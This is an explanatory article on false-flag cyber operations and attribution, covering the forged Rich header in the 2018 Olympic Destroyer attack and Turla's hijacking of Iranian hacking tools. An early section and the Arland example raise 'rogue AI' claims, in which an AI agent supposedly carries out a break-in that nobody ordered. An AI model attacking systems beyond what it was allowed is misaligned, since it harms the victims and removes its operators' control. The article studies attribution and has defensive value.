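# False-flag cyber operations and planted attribution evidence

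## How cyberattacks are traced, and what a false flag is

A false-flag cyber operation is one in which hackers arrange the evidence so that a particular other party is blamed. The name comes from naval warfare. Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, gives the example of the British ship Baralong, which flew the American flag during the First World War, while the United States was still at peace with Germany, and then fired on a German submarine. Hackers can falsify technical traces, such as the language of a note left in a program or the hours at which they seem to have been working.

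Attribution is the judgement of who carried out a cyberattack, and it has to come before an indictment, a sanction or a counterattack. Blaming the wrong party is called misattribution, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The main danger is retaliation against that party. Maurer distinguishes impersonating someone who exists from hiding behind an invented name, because impersonation may make a real bystander suffer for the attack.

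AI has added another way to deflect blame. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line to carry out tasks over many steps, and those tasks can include break-ins. A rogue AI is an AI system that takes harmful actions no person or state ordered. A state or company makes a rogue-AI claim when it says that a rogue AI carried out an attack traced to it. If a government traces an attack to a rival state and the rival blames a rogue AI, does the record of disguised state operations give that government reason to suspect that the claim is another disguise?

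### The machine, the group and the state

The question of who carried out a cyberattack has more than one correct answer. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Lin distinguishes between the machine that an attack came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. Investigators often cannot name the person, so they usually identify a threat group instead. A threat group is a set of intrusions that investigators treat as the work of one team, under a name they assign.

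Lin's hypothetical case shows how widely the answers can differ. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas, but George has taken over her machine from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime gang. The gang's boss is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, the officer mentioned to him over dinner that a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

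Investigators might use network logs and a search warrant to trace an attack from San Francisco to Arkansas and then to a computer in Greece. That evidence would not show who used the computer, since the person could have logged in with a stolen account. Whether Russia, China or Greece should be held responsible is a legal and political judgement, which Lin argues technical evidence cannot settle.

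The American security firm Mandiant worked through all three levels in its 2013 report on a group it called APT1. According to Lin, Mandiant traced large volumes of intrusion traffic to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the attackers' remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It then profiled several online personas, without being sure of anyone's real name. Finally, it pointed to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, whose mission, resources and location matched the group's. Mandiant had high confidence in the match but conceded that another well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers could have been doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

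### The evidence, and how easily an outsider could fake it

Investigators trace cyberattacks using several kinds of evidence. One of the most useful is the command-and-control server, a machine from which attackers send orders to infected computers. How hard each kind of evidence is to fake in a false flag depends on how much a forger would need to know or control to produce it.

| Evidence | What it can suggest | How easily an outsider could fake it |
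|---|---|---|
| Language and working hours | Where the attackers live | Very easily, since both can rest on small details in a file |
| Malware code | A link to earlier attacks that used the same rare tool | Easily if the tool is public; with difficulty if its source code is still secret |
| Servers | A link to earlier attacks run from the same machines or accounts | With difficulty, since a close match usually takes access to the other group's machines |
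| Working methods | A team with known habits | In part: published reports describe the habits, but the forger must keep up the act for months |
| Choice of victims | Whose interests the attack served | With difficulty, because the attackers still need to reach the targets they want |
| Secret intelligence | Who gave the order | With great difficulty, because the forger would have to deceive unseen listeners |

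Language clues often survive by accident. A blog post by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) explains that a malicious file can automatically pick up details of the computer that produced it, including a user name or an operation's codename. Such details are good evidence only if the attackers overlooked them. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*, describe how analysts with enough samples can use timestamps to chart when a team builds its programs, then work out its working hours and infer a time zone. Timestamps are easy to alter, and so are less obvious records. The attackers of the 2018 Winter Olympics forged a Rich header, an undocumented record in many Windows programs of the tools used to build them. A patient state could mislead analysts without altering anything. Maurer notes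 that it could employ hackers who speak the language of the country it wants to blame and work that country's hours.

Code is better evidence when only one group has it. Analysts who find the Snake malware first suspect Turla, a Russian espionage group tied to the FSB, because Turla guards that tool. But Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade warn that code can change hands when developers change employers, teams share tools, or source code leaks. They give more weight to servers, which even rich groups reuse because maintaining them takes money and effort. Attackers normally reach their servers through anonymising services, but one careless direct connection can expose the region they work from.

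The choice of victims is harder to fake because it follows from what the attackers want. A spy service that needs a certain ministry's files has to break into that ministry, even if it plants foreign-language text in its code. But inferring the culprit from the victim is still unreliable, because an attractive target can draw several groups at once and analysts tend to see the enemy they expect.

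Investigators don't have to rely on any single piece of this evidence. After the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, in which hackers hid malware in updates to widely used network software, investigators blamed APT29, a group backed by Russia. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) lists the evidence the investigators used: code similar to the group's earlier tools, the design of the command-and-control servers, months of quiet access with legitimate passwords, and a list of victims that included US government agencies. A forger would have had to reproduce all of these. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, US government investigators combine evidence in much the same way and check the victim's evidence against other sources.

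Governments can also use spies and intercepted communications. Lin observes that if a source in a foreign leader's office reported the order for an attack, that report and technical evidence together could settle who was responsible. Monitoring tools already in place reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. But outsiders cannot check such evidence. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade write that intelligence agencies can identify the culprit but cannot publicly prove the case.

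Because of that gap, a false flag can be useful even when it fools no spy service. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, suggests that the aim may be to weaken public confidence in attribution and, as a result, the political will to respond. Maurer adds that, because very few states can attribute attacks with high confidence, a state might use a thin disguise to send a message to one capable rival while most other countries miss it.

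### Why two firms can disagree about one intrusion

Threat groups are categories that analysts define using judgement. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has published its procedure. Analysts first gather similar activity into a cluster. In one hypothetical example, an attacker with unknown motives enters several medical organisations through the same software flaws and uses the same servers, and Unit 42 labels the cluster CL-UNK-0042. Once a researcher is confident that a single actor is responsible, the cluster becomes a temporary group, which may later be formally named. Along the way, analysts score each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility. DomainTools, another security firm, treats attribution as a matter of degree, ranging from finding that intrusions look alike to naming a culprit.

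Two competent firms can follow such procedures and reach different answers. One reason is that each sees only part of an attack. An antivirus company may have the malware without the network traffic, and an internet provider the reverse. *Wave your false flags!*, a Securelist summary by the Kaspersky researchers who wrote the 2016 paper, says that no company sees all of any group's activity.

Firms also define groups differently. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe some analysts who sort attacks by shared tools, others by servers, and others by the kind of target. If an intrusion uses one group's tool and another group's server, a firm that sorts by tools and a firm that sorts by servers will assign it to different groups, even though both have the facts right. An attacker who uses a rival's malware as a false flag may therefore mislead the first firm but not the second.

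### The first catalogue of deceptions

Before 2016, researchers discussed such tricks among themselves, but according to Securelist, nobody had publicly substantiated them. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's paper was the first systematic account. It groups its cases under language, tasking (who sets a group's targets), hacktivism and blame shifting.

Cloud Atlas, a group that spied mainly on Russian officials and diplomats, left conflicting language clues. Its phone malware contained Arabic text in one version and Hindi characters in another, along with the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen". Its connections seemed to come from South Korea because they ran through hijacked home routers there. The group also appears to have recognised researchers' computers and sent them an unrelated program with the marks of Chinese malware. The clues pointed to too many places to frame anyone, and some of the words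 may have come from borrowed code.

The victims of the hacking group Wild Neutron included law firms, Bitcoin companies and a jihadist web forum, and researchers concluded that the group probably worked for hire. If so, investigators could not identify a single sponsor from its choice of victims, even though nobody had disguised that choice.

The hacktivist cases involve invented groups. Lazarus, the threat group tied to North Korea, attacked Sony under the name "Guardians of Peace", a group with no activity before or after the attack. Observers soon recognized it as a front. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade rate the Russian group Sofacy as much better at this kind of deception, and suspect it of posing as a pro-Islamic State group called CyberCaliphate.

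A false flag, in the strict sense, is an attempt to shift blame onto someone else, and some attempts are more convincing than others. The makers of Duqu 2.0, an advanced spying program, put the words "ugly.gorilla" in one component. This was the alias of a Chinese officer whom the United States had publicly indicted, so anyone who searched for the phrase would find him. But the officer's group was not a serious suspect, because the program shared so much structure with the original Duqu that its makers must have had the secret source code. TigerMilk, a group that attacked Peruvian institutions, signed its malware with the same stolen certificate as Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The certificate had expired years before and no longer helped the malware to run, so the researchers could think of no purpose for it except to mislead.

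Turla misled investigators more successfully in November 2012. A European victim had grown suspicious and called in investigators, who left the infected machine online while they worked. Turla used its last access to install Quarian, a rare Chinese program that contacted servers in Beijing, and then deleted its own malware. The investigators spent many hours chasing a Chinese group. Planted evidence means traces placed in malware or on a network to mislead investigators, and in this case it was an entire working program with a real connection to Beijing.

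These accounts are more useful as illustrations of method than as proof of who was responsible. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade withheld some evidence for legal and commercial reasons, and they present the links between groups and countries as commonly held beliefs, not as their own claims.

### One intrusion, told four ways

In an invented example, hackers working for one state, Arland, break into the energy ministry of another, Belmark, and copy its files. A third state, Corvia, has its own well-known hacking group.

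In a **false flag**, attackers plant evidence so that a particular other party will be blamed. For example, the Arland team puts Corvian words and a piece of the Corvian group's malware into its program so that Belmark will blame Corvia.

A **false front** is an invented non-state identity, such as a hacktivist group or a ransomware gang, that claims a state's operation. In this case, Arland invents a band of activists, the River Brigade, which publishes the files and takes the credit. Belmark may chase people who do not exist, but no real party is accused. The distinction is less clear if the River Brigade professes loyalty to a real movement, as CyberCaliphate did to Islamic State, because the disguise then implicates that movement too.

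**Infrastructure hijacking** means secretly taking over another group's servers, tools or access and working through them. Here the Arland team breaks into the Corvian group's command-and-control server and uses the Corvians' existing access to enter the ministry's network. The traces that lead to Corvia are authentic, and Arland may have wanted the access more than the disguise. Turla hijacked Iranian hackers' infrastructure in a similar way.

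The last version is **innocent code reuse**. An Arland programmer copies a routine that the Corvian group once used, because it is public and it works. Belmark's investigators recognise the routine and blame Corvia, although the programmer did not mean to mislead them.

Belmark could find Corvian code on its network in three of these four cases. Investigators cannot tell from the code alone whether someone planted, hijacked or borrowed it, so they have to look for other traces that fit only one of these explanations.

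A rogue-AI claim differs from all four. Suppose Belmark traces the break-in to Arland's own computers, and Arland replies that one of its AI agents did it without orders. Arland is admitting where the attack came from but denying intent, whereas a false flag is meant to put the blame on someone else. The dispute therefore shifts from which machine was used to whether Arland is responsible.

Lin discusses a close parallel in which a warship fires on an American vessel in peacetime and its government blames a rogue captain. That government has to show that it gave no such order. It might hand over the captain's orders and message traffic, let American investigators question the crew, or put the captain on trial. The burden falls on the government because states generally answer for their armed forces, whose ships and uniforms carry national markings. Lin finds it unclear how far that rule applies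 in cyberspace. He borrows a scale of state involvement that ranges from banning hacking but being unable to stop it, through tolerating, encouraging and directing it, to conducting it. Arland's story fits none of these steps neatly, since Arland ran the agent but says it ordered nothing.

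## Olympic Destroyer: the 2018 attack that pointed to North Korea and China

The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics is a real example of the first Arland story, in which hackers put another group's traces into their own malware. The hackers sabotaged the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with malware made to look North Korean. The United States and Britain blame Sandworm, a group they identify as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Security firms soon found clues pointing to three different countries, and no government formally accused Russia for more than two and a half years.

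### The attack on the opening ceremony

The most detailed account is the US Department of Justice's indictment of six GRU officers, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020). Prosecutors describe the attack as a response to the International Olympic Committee's decision on 5 December 2017 to bar Russian athletes from competing under their own flag, after investigators found that Russia ran a state doping programme. The dates in the indictment fit this motive only loosely. Unit 74455 started preparing deceptive emails to Olympic targets in early November, a month before the ban, and started work on the malware attack the day before the ban. If the officers wanted revenge, they were probably reacting to the long doping investigation and a punishment they could see coming.

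By 21 December the hackers were inside a company that provided IT support to the Games. In January they took over an administrator's account at the company and ran scripts to extract passwords from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers. On the evening of 9 February they released a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer.

The worm collected passwords from each machine, added them to a new copy of itself, and used them to enter other machines. It also carried a wiper, a component that destroys data. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, an analysis by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, the wiper spent an hour overwriting files in shared network folders. It then deleted backups, disabled services and restarted the computer, leaving it unusable.

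Andy Greenberg, a journalist who wrote a book on Sandworm, described that night on the podcast Darknet Diaries. Sang-jin Oh, who ran the Games' IT, was sitting in the stadium during the countdown when his phone filled with messages. Something was wiping the servers that controlled logins, one after another. The stadium's Wi-Fi, its television screens and the official app failed, and some ticket holders could not get in. Oh's staff rebuilt servers, but the worm wiped them again, so around midnight the staff disconnected the whole network. At about 5 a.m. they isolated the malware with the help of AhnLab, a Korean security company. They finished restoring the systems just before 8 a.m., in time for the day's events.

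The worm also stopped the ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort. Kaspersky examined a server there and found that the hackers had launched the worm from the machine that controlled the lifts. It concluded that the hackers had meant to disable the lifts. The hackers also targeted two companies that supplied timekeeping for the Games. Greenberg suspects that they hoped to corrupt the event results, although the indictment describes only attempts to get into the companies' networks.

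### The clues that pointed to North Korea

North Korea was an obvious suspect because it is still formally at war with South Korea and had hacked it many times. Greenberg says North Korea was his first guess.

Several details in the malware seemed to confirm that guess. Cisco's threat-research team, Talos, reviewed them in a blog post on 26 February, Rascagneres and Lee's *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?* (2018). The weakest was a file name. Bluenoroff, the bank-robbing branch of Lazarus, had used files called evtdiag.exe, evtsys.exe and evtchk.bat in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh, and Olympic Destroyer checked infected computers for a file called evtchk.txt. Talos called this a clue, but "nowhere near proof".

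The wiping routine was a closer match. To save time, both Bluenoroff's wiper and Olympic Destroyer's overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of a large file, which is enough to ruin it. Talos had not seen this exact logic anywhere else. Kaspersky gave the match less weight because Bluenoroff's routine went on to rename and delete the file, while Olympic Destroyer's stopped after overwriting it. More importantly, the British defence company BAE Systems had already published both the file names and the wiping routine in its reports on the bank attack, so anyone who wanted to imitate Bluenoroff could have looked them up.

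Both groups of malware also locked some components with a password, which the program had to supply before they would run. Lazarus did this to stop analysts from examining captured files. Its passwords were more than 30 characters long, and it never stored them in the malware. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the worm had to carry it because it spread without anyone to type it in. The hackers had copied Lazarus's technique, but a password stored in the malware gives no protection from analysts, and Kaspersky thought Lazarus unlikely to have used one.

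The most convincing clue pointing to North Korea was the Rich header, a record of the tools used to build a Windows program. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware.

### The clues that pointed to China

The Israeli company Intezer specialises in finding code shared by different malware. On 12 February, three days after the attack, it announced links between the malware and Chinese groups. SecurityWeek quotes the company as finding "numerous small code fragments" that it considered unique to three of these groups, APT3, APT10 and APT12.

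Intezer found that 18.5 percent of Olympic Destroyer's code also appeared in an APT3 tool for stealing passwords from a computer's memory. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because APT3 had based its tool on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Two teams that both start from Mimikatz will share a good deal of code even if they have never heard of each other.

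Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, published *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* two days after Intezer's announcement. The paper explains that software can measure how many bytes two programs share, but an expert still has to decide whether the shared part means anything. If analysts count matches of only a few functions, they can make a plausible case against North Korea, China or Russia from the same file. Recorded Future found small resemblances to Lazarus malware in its own search and declined to name a culprit.

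Intezer's link to APT10 is harder to dismiss. Intezer reported that Olympic Destroyer shared a function for generating encryption keys that only APT10 had used before, and Talos offered no innocent explanation for the match. But Intezer could only check the samples it had collected. The programmers of Olympic Destroyer might have copied the function from APT10 to mislead investigators, or both teams might have taken it from an unidentified source.

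### The clues that pointed to Russia

Talos also noticed that Olympic Destroyer resembled NotPetya, a destructive worm that Sandworm had disguised as ransomware and released in Ukraine in 2017. Both worms stole passwords with code derived from Mimikatz, passed them back to the main program in the same way, and spread using the same two Windows administration tools. But Greenberg says the two did not appear to share any code, and legitimate tools are available to everyone. Kaspersky found that the commands the two worms used to erase logs and backups had the same purpose but were clearly programmed differently. Security blogs had already discussed these commands.

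NotPetya had also spread using EternalBlue and EternalRomance, two methods of breaking into Windows that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Olympic Destroyer used neither, but it loaded four data structures from a published demonstration of EternalBlue into memory and never used them. Microsoft's security team announced that Olympic Destroyer used EternalRomance, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

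Talos thought the attackers had probably left the structures as a trap, but allowed that they might be remnants of an abandoned feature. The second explanation now looks more plausible, because a trap that pointed to NotPetya would have led analysts to the unit's own earlier work. The indictment says two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. If that is right, the resemblance to NotPetya, which Talos had listed among the doubtful clues, was the most accurate clue in the malware. Nobody could have relied on it in February 2018, since any competent imitator could have produced the same resemblance.

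### Which clues did the attackers plant?

One way to distinguish planted evidence from ordinary code reuse is to check whether a trace helped the malware function. Olympic Destroyer needed stolen passwords to spread, so its makers had a practical reason to include code from Mimikatz whether or not they knew that APT3 had used it. That makes the 18.5 percent overlap poor evidence of an attempt to frame China. The copied Rich header, however, had no effect on how the program ran. Microsoft's tools produce an accurate header automatically, so someone had to go to extra trouble to replace it.

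The test is less decisive for the other North Korean clues, because any wiper needs a wiping routine and its files need names. But the indictment alleges that in the months before the attack the officers studied Lazarus's malware samples, system tools and wipers in order to mimic them. If so, they copied the wiping routine on purpose, and very likely the file name too.

There is no comparable evidence for China. The indictment refers to the unit's imitation of "other hacking groups" but names only Lazarus. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) states that the GRU tried to disguise itself as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, but it gives no basis for the claim about China. British officials may have based that claim on the APT10 function or on unpublished information. The public evidence proves the frame-up of North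 Korea but not of China, although the British claim may well be true.

### How Kaspersky exposed the forged header

When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's tools, the linker joins the separate pieces into one file and writes a short, lightly scrambled list, called the Rich header, near the start of it. Each entry gives a tool that made some of the pieces, the tool's version, and the number of pieces. A program made from three C++ source files, for example, has an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three. Rascagnères and Mercer (2018), in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, a later conference paper from Talos, note that tools for comparing code generally ignore the Rich header.

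On 13 February Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was the same as the one in earlier Bluenoroff samples. No other file in the company's collection, harmless or malicious, had that header. Such a rare match would normally be strong evidence of a common author, but its strength depends on how likely it is that someone copied the header.

Kaspersky has given two slightly different accounts of how it reacted to the match. Its press release, *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), says the match led researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. Its technical report, *The devil's in the Rich header*, describes the match as too good to be true and suspicious from the start. In both accounts, the company held back from blaming Lazarus. The weak password was unlike Lazarus, and the motive was doubtful because the sister of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un,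 was attending the ceremony.

Igor Soumenkov, a Kaspersky researcher, then checked whether the header was true of the file it sat in. The argument went as follows.

1. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software, from three C++ source files. That was an accurate description of the Bluenoroff sample.
2. The Olympic Destroyer wiper contained references to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
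3. Kaspersky built test programs with different versions of Visual Studio and compared them with the wiper. The wiper's startup code matched only the code that Visual Studio 2010 produces.
4. A normal program built with Visual Studio 2010 has entries for the 2010 tools in its header. The wiper's header had none. It did have entries for Visual Studio 6 code, and the wiper contained no such code.
5. As a final check, Kaspersky rebuilt the wiper's code with Visual Studio 2010. The resulting header was completely different.

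The only reasonable explanation was that someone had copied the header from a Bluenoroff file. Rascagnères and Mercer reached the same conclusion, although they thought the copied header indicated Visual Studio 2003. The header includes some entries marked 2003, which Kaspersky attributes to a newer set of Windows libraries that the Bluenoroff programmers used with the older software. The disagreement does not affect the conclusion, because both teams found that the wiper was built with Visual Studio 2010.

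Kaspersky then found a version of the wiper with a genuine header. Someone had uploaded it to the malware-scanning website VirusTotal from France, where the Olympic IT provider Atos has its headquarters. This version lacked the usual one-hour delay before shutting a computer down. Its timestamp was 10:42 GMT on 9 February, well over an hour after the attack on the ski resorts began and minutes before the opening ceremony. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had wanted faster results, built a new version in a hurry, and forgotten to add the fake header.

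Kaspersky treated this timestamp with caution. But according to the indictment, published more than two years later, the attackers released the wiper inside an Olympic IT company's network at about 7:42 p.m. in Korea (10:42 GMT). This agreement makes the timestamp more believable, unless the prosecutors got the time from the file itself.

Proving that the header was forged did not show who had forged it. Vitaly Kamluk, who led Kaspersky's research in the Asia-Pacific region, compared the header to another person's DNA left at a crime scene. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that he was certain the attackers had planted it but did not know who they were. In principle, Lazarus could have forged its own header so that investigators would find the forgery and clear North Korea. Kaspersky considered this unlikely because attackers cannot easily judge how skilled the investigators will be.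 If the analysts had stopped after finding the match, they would have correctly blamed Lazarus, and the plan would have failed.

The clues that pointed to Russia could also have been planted. The attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that the Russian group Sofacy had also used. But both companies accepted bitcoin from anybody, and a year earlier Kaspersky had caught Lazarus planting Russian clues in attacks on banks. In March 2018, Kaspersky could not tell whether Sofacy was taking revenge on Lazarus or a third party was framing Sofacy.

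### How investigators traced the attack to Russia

By 25 February, sixteen days after the attack, the Washington Post had reported that unnamed American intelligence officials blamed the GRU. The South China Morning Post's version of the story, *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'* (2018), cites an intelligence report that the GRU had gained access to as many as 300 Olympic computers by early February. The officials said the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses and other tricks to make the intrusions look North Korean. They also linked the hackers to the GRU centre behind NotPetya, called Unit 74455 in the later indictment.

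Outsiders could not check any of this, and according to the report, nobody had established whether this access had caused the disruption at the ceremony. Kaspersky complained that stories from anonymous sources "only spread rumors". This was a fair criticism of the evidence, even though the officials' account matched the formal accusations of 2020.

Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American security firm FireEye, found evidence linking the attack to Russia without relying on secret information. As Greenberg told Darknet Diaries, Matonis set aside the worm, which contained the planted evidence, and looked at how the hackers had first got in. From November 2017, they had emailed infected Word documents to Olympic targets. Matonis found one of these documents on VirusTotal and worked out that the hackers had made it with a tool called Malicious Macro Generator. He then searched for other documents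 with the same features and narrowed a large set down to a few. Some of these targeted Ukrainian companies, government agencies and LGBT activists, who were much more likely to interest Russia than North Korea or China.

He next traced the servers that the documents contacted. For each domain name, he looked up every internet address it had ever used and followed the connections from there. After a few steps he reached account-loginserve.com, which he recognised from an FBI alert about the hackers who broke into the systems of American state election boards in 2016. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged GRU officers over the election hacking and attributed the attacks on the state boards to Unit 74455. Matonis could now connect the Olympic emails to that unit.

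Each step in this chain leaves some room for error. Different teams can use the same document-making tool, and unrelated customers can rent the same internet address at different times. Kaspersky had followed a similar trail without success, from a server in Argentina through a reseller in Bulgaria and a privacy service in Norway to a small network in Kazakhstan. But Matonis's result was harder to fake than anything in the worm. A forger would have needed to know about the election hackers' servers, link the Olympic emails to them through several intermediate steps, choose Ukrainian victims to match, and hope that an analyst would eventually look for the connection.

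The indictment also supports Matonis's conclusion. One of the six officers, Anatoliy Kovalev, was already facing charges over the 2016 election hacking. Prosecutors now accused him of writing many of the deceptive emails sent to Olympic officials and athletes. They thus alleged that the same man had worked on both operations, which Matonis had linked through their servers.

A grand jury in Pittsburgh returned the indictment on 15 October 2020, and the Justice Department announced it on 19 October. Britain made its own accusation the same day. Its National Cyber Security Centre judged with high confidence that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly" responsible, a phrase it defined as a probability of at least 95 percent.

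### Who blamed whom, and when

| Date | Who | What they said or found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Games | Russian government | Others will accuse Russia of hacking the Games, without evidence |
| 12 February 2018 | Talos | Methods similar to NotPetya's |
| 12 February | Intezer | Code links to Chinese groups |
| 13 February | Kaspersky, in private | A header identical to Bluenoroff's |
| 14 February | Recorded Future | Small overlaps with Chinese and North Korean malware; no culprit named |
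| By 25 February | Unnamed US officials | The GRU did it and posed as North Korea |
| 26 February | Talos | The clues contradict each other; no culprit named |
| 8 March | Kaspersky | The North Korean header is a forgery; culprit unknown |
| By October 2020 | Matonis | Servers linked to the hackers of US election boards |
| 19 October 2020 | United States and Britain | Unit 74455 of the GRU |

The disguise had mixed success. It led to contradictory public findings in the first weeks, and Kaspersky, by one of its own accounts, briefly accepted the North Korean clue. But the wrong answers came from companies, and no government in this record acted on them. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that if the United States had mistakenly blamed North Korea, the result could have been sanctions or even war. U.S. intelligence officials seem to have had the right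 suspect before Kaspersky published proof of the forgery.

Greenberg recalls that the Russian government denied involvement before the Games, predicting that others would accuse it, without evidence, of a cyberattack. When the accusations became official in 2020, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Moscow had repeatedly rejected them. Unlike Arland in the rogue-AI example, Russia did not even concede that the attack came from its own computers.

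Talos had warned about such denials in its February post: "Every time there is misattribution it gives adversaries something to hide behind." The real culprit can cite the mistaken attribution in its own defence. Even after Kaspersky exposed the forged header, a government accused of the Olympic attack could cite Intezer's discovery of Chinese code and Talos's failure to find a clear culprit. Talos therefore advised against basing attribution on malware alone.

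### What settled the question, and what is still secret

Analysis of the malware discredited the strongest evidence against North Korea but did not identify Russia as the attacker. The public case against Russia rests mainly on the servers and emails that Matonis examined and on the choice of victims. Intelligence and law-enforcement evidence then extended the case from a group to named officers.

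That last body of evidence is mostly secret. The indictment contains details that nobody could learn from the worm. It says, for instance, that Pliskin worked in January 2018 on the code that stopped computers from restarting, and that shortly after the attack the hackers logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects. Greenberg supposes that American or allied spies had broken into the hackers' own systems.

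Some of the evidence may have come from more ordinary sources. The officers ran part of the operation from Gmail accounts, and the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) acknowledges help from Google, Facebook, Twitter, Talos, the South Korean authorities and British intelligence. Neither government has explained how it knew about the study of Lazarus's malware, or why it waited until 2020 to accuse Russia formally. Prosecutors would have to show more of their evidence at a trial, but Russia is very unlikely to hand over its six intelligence officers, who remain legally presumed innocent.

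## How Turla took over Iranian hackers' tools and servers

The makers of Olympic Destroyer copied another group's traces into their own malware. Turla, the Russian espionage group tied to the FSB, went further by breaking into Iranian hackers' servers, stealing their tools, and sending its own commands to computers the hackers had already infected. An investigator who followed the evidence to Iran would have found real Iranian malware and servers.

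The case became public in June 2019, when Symantec's *Waterbug* (2019) described a single intrusion in the Middle East in which Turla had apparently worked through a server belonging to APT34, an espionage group tied to Iran. Four months later, the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a much larger operation in a joint advisory, which they issued in two nearly identical versions, the NSA's (2019) and the NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019). The agencies name APT34 only in connection with one control panel and otherwise refer to Iranian groups in general.

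### Two implants first credited to Turla

In November 2017 the NCSC warned that Turla was using two implants, Neuron and Nautilus, alongside its own Snake malware. An implant is malware that stays on a computer and carries out an attacker's orders. A second warning, in January 2018, was titled *Turla group update Neuron malware*. Readers would naturally have concluded that Turla wrote both implants. Because only Turla uses Snake, finding an unfamiliar tool next to it was good evidence that Turla was using that tool, but much weaker evidence that Turla had made it.

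The agencies and other researchers then found the implants on more victims. A large cluster in the Middle East included military establishments, government departments and universities. Some of these victims had no Snake on their networks. By October 2019 the NCSC and the NSA judged that the implants were "very likely Iranian in origin" and that the people behind them almost certainly did not know that Turla was using them.

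Britain had initially attributed Iranian tools to Russians, the opposite of the mistake a Russian false flag would be meant to cause. The title of the second warning may still have been accurate, because Turla at some point stole the code it needed to build its own versions of Neuron.

### How the agencies worked out who was using whose tools

The agencies looked at which internet addresses had connected to each implant. Turla's servers had installed and run some of the implants. Others had received earlier connections from rented servers that security researchers associate with Iranian groups. In some cases, an Iranian-linked address seems to have installed the implant, and Turla's servers connected to it later.

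That order of events is good evidence that the Iranians reached those machines first, if researchers assigned the addresses to the right groups. It does not show how Turla got access, because the Iranians might have shared it. But Turla needed the right cryptographic keys to connect to the implants, and the agencies thought it probably also had the Iranians' controller software.

In other cases, Turla installed Neuron on machines it already controlled through Snake, and every connection came from Turla's servers. The agencies concluded that Turla was testing the stolen tools on existing victims before installing them on new ones. These cases show that Turla could run Iranian malware without Iranian servers.

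The best evidence about the relationship between the two sides came from Turla's search for web shells that the Iranians had also left on some of their victims' servers. A web shell is a small script that lets an attacker control a web server by sending it what look like ordinary web requests. Turla used networks it had already infected with Snake to look for one particular Iranian web shell in at least 35 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Investigators recovered a log from one Snake victim with results for more than 3,500 addresses. Turla's software had marked the promising ones "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". Turla appears to have used the shells it found to get into networks and install more tools.

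The shell responded only to commands encrypted with the right key, so Turla must have had it. But Turla tried thousands of addresses, which it would have had no reason to do if it knew where all the shells were. The agencies therefore concluded that Turla understood the Iranian tools well but did not know everywhere the Iranians had put them. This makes cooperation unlikely, because a willing partner could have handed over a list. The scan does not prove hostility by itself, since a cautious partner could in theory have shared the key and withheld the list.

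The figures measure how widely Turla searched, not how many organisations it broke into. RFE/RL's *Russian Hackers Hijacked Iranian Group To Hide While Launching Attacks* cites an official statement, released with the advisory, that Turla attacked organisations in more than 35 countries, but the advisory supports only the claim that Turla scanned addresses in at least 35.

### The intrusion through APT34's control panel

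APT34 ran some of its operations through Poison Frog, a control panel on its command-and-control servers. The agencies found that Turla had connected to Poison Frog panels directly from its own servers and had ordered infected computers to download more tools. Symantec published a timeline of one such case.

| Date | What happened on the victim's network |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Earliest sign of APT34 |
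| 11 January 2018 | A tool linked to Turla appears on one computer |
| 12 January 2018 | The same computer downloads a password stealer from an APT34 server, through Poison Frog |
| 12 January 2018 | Turla tools appear on two more computers, with no sign of APT34's servers; APT34 had earlier infected one of the two |
| 5 September 2018 | Neptun, one of Turla's own implants, installs a similar password stealer on another computer |

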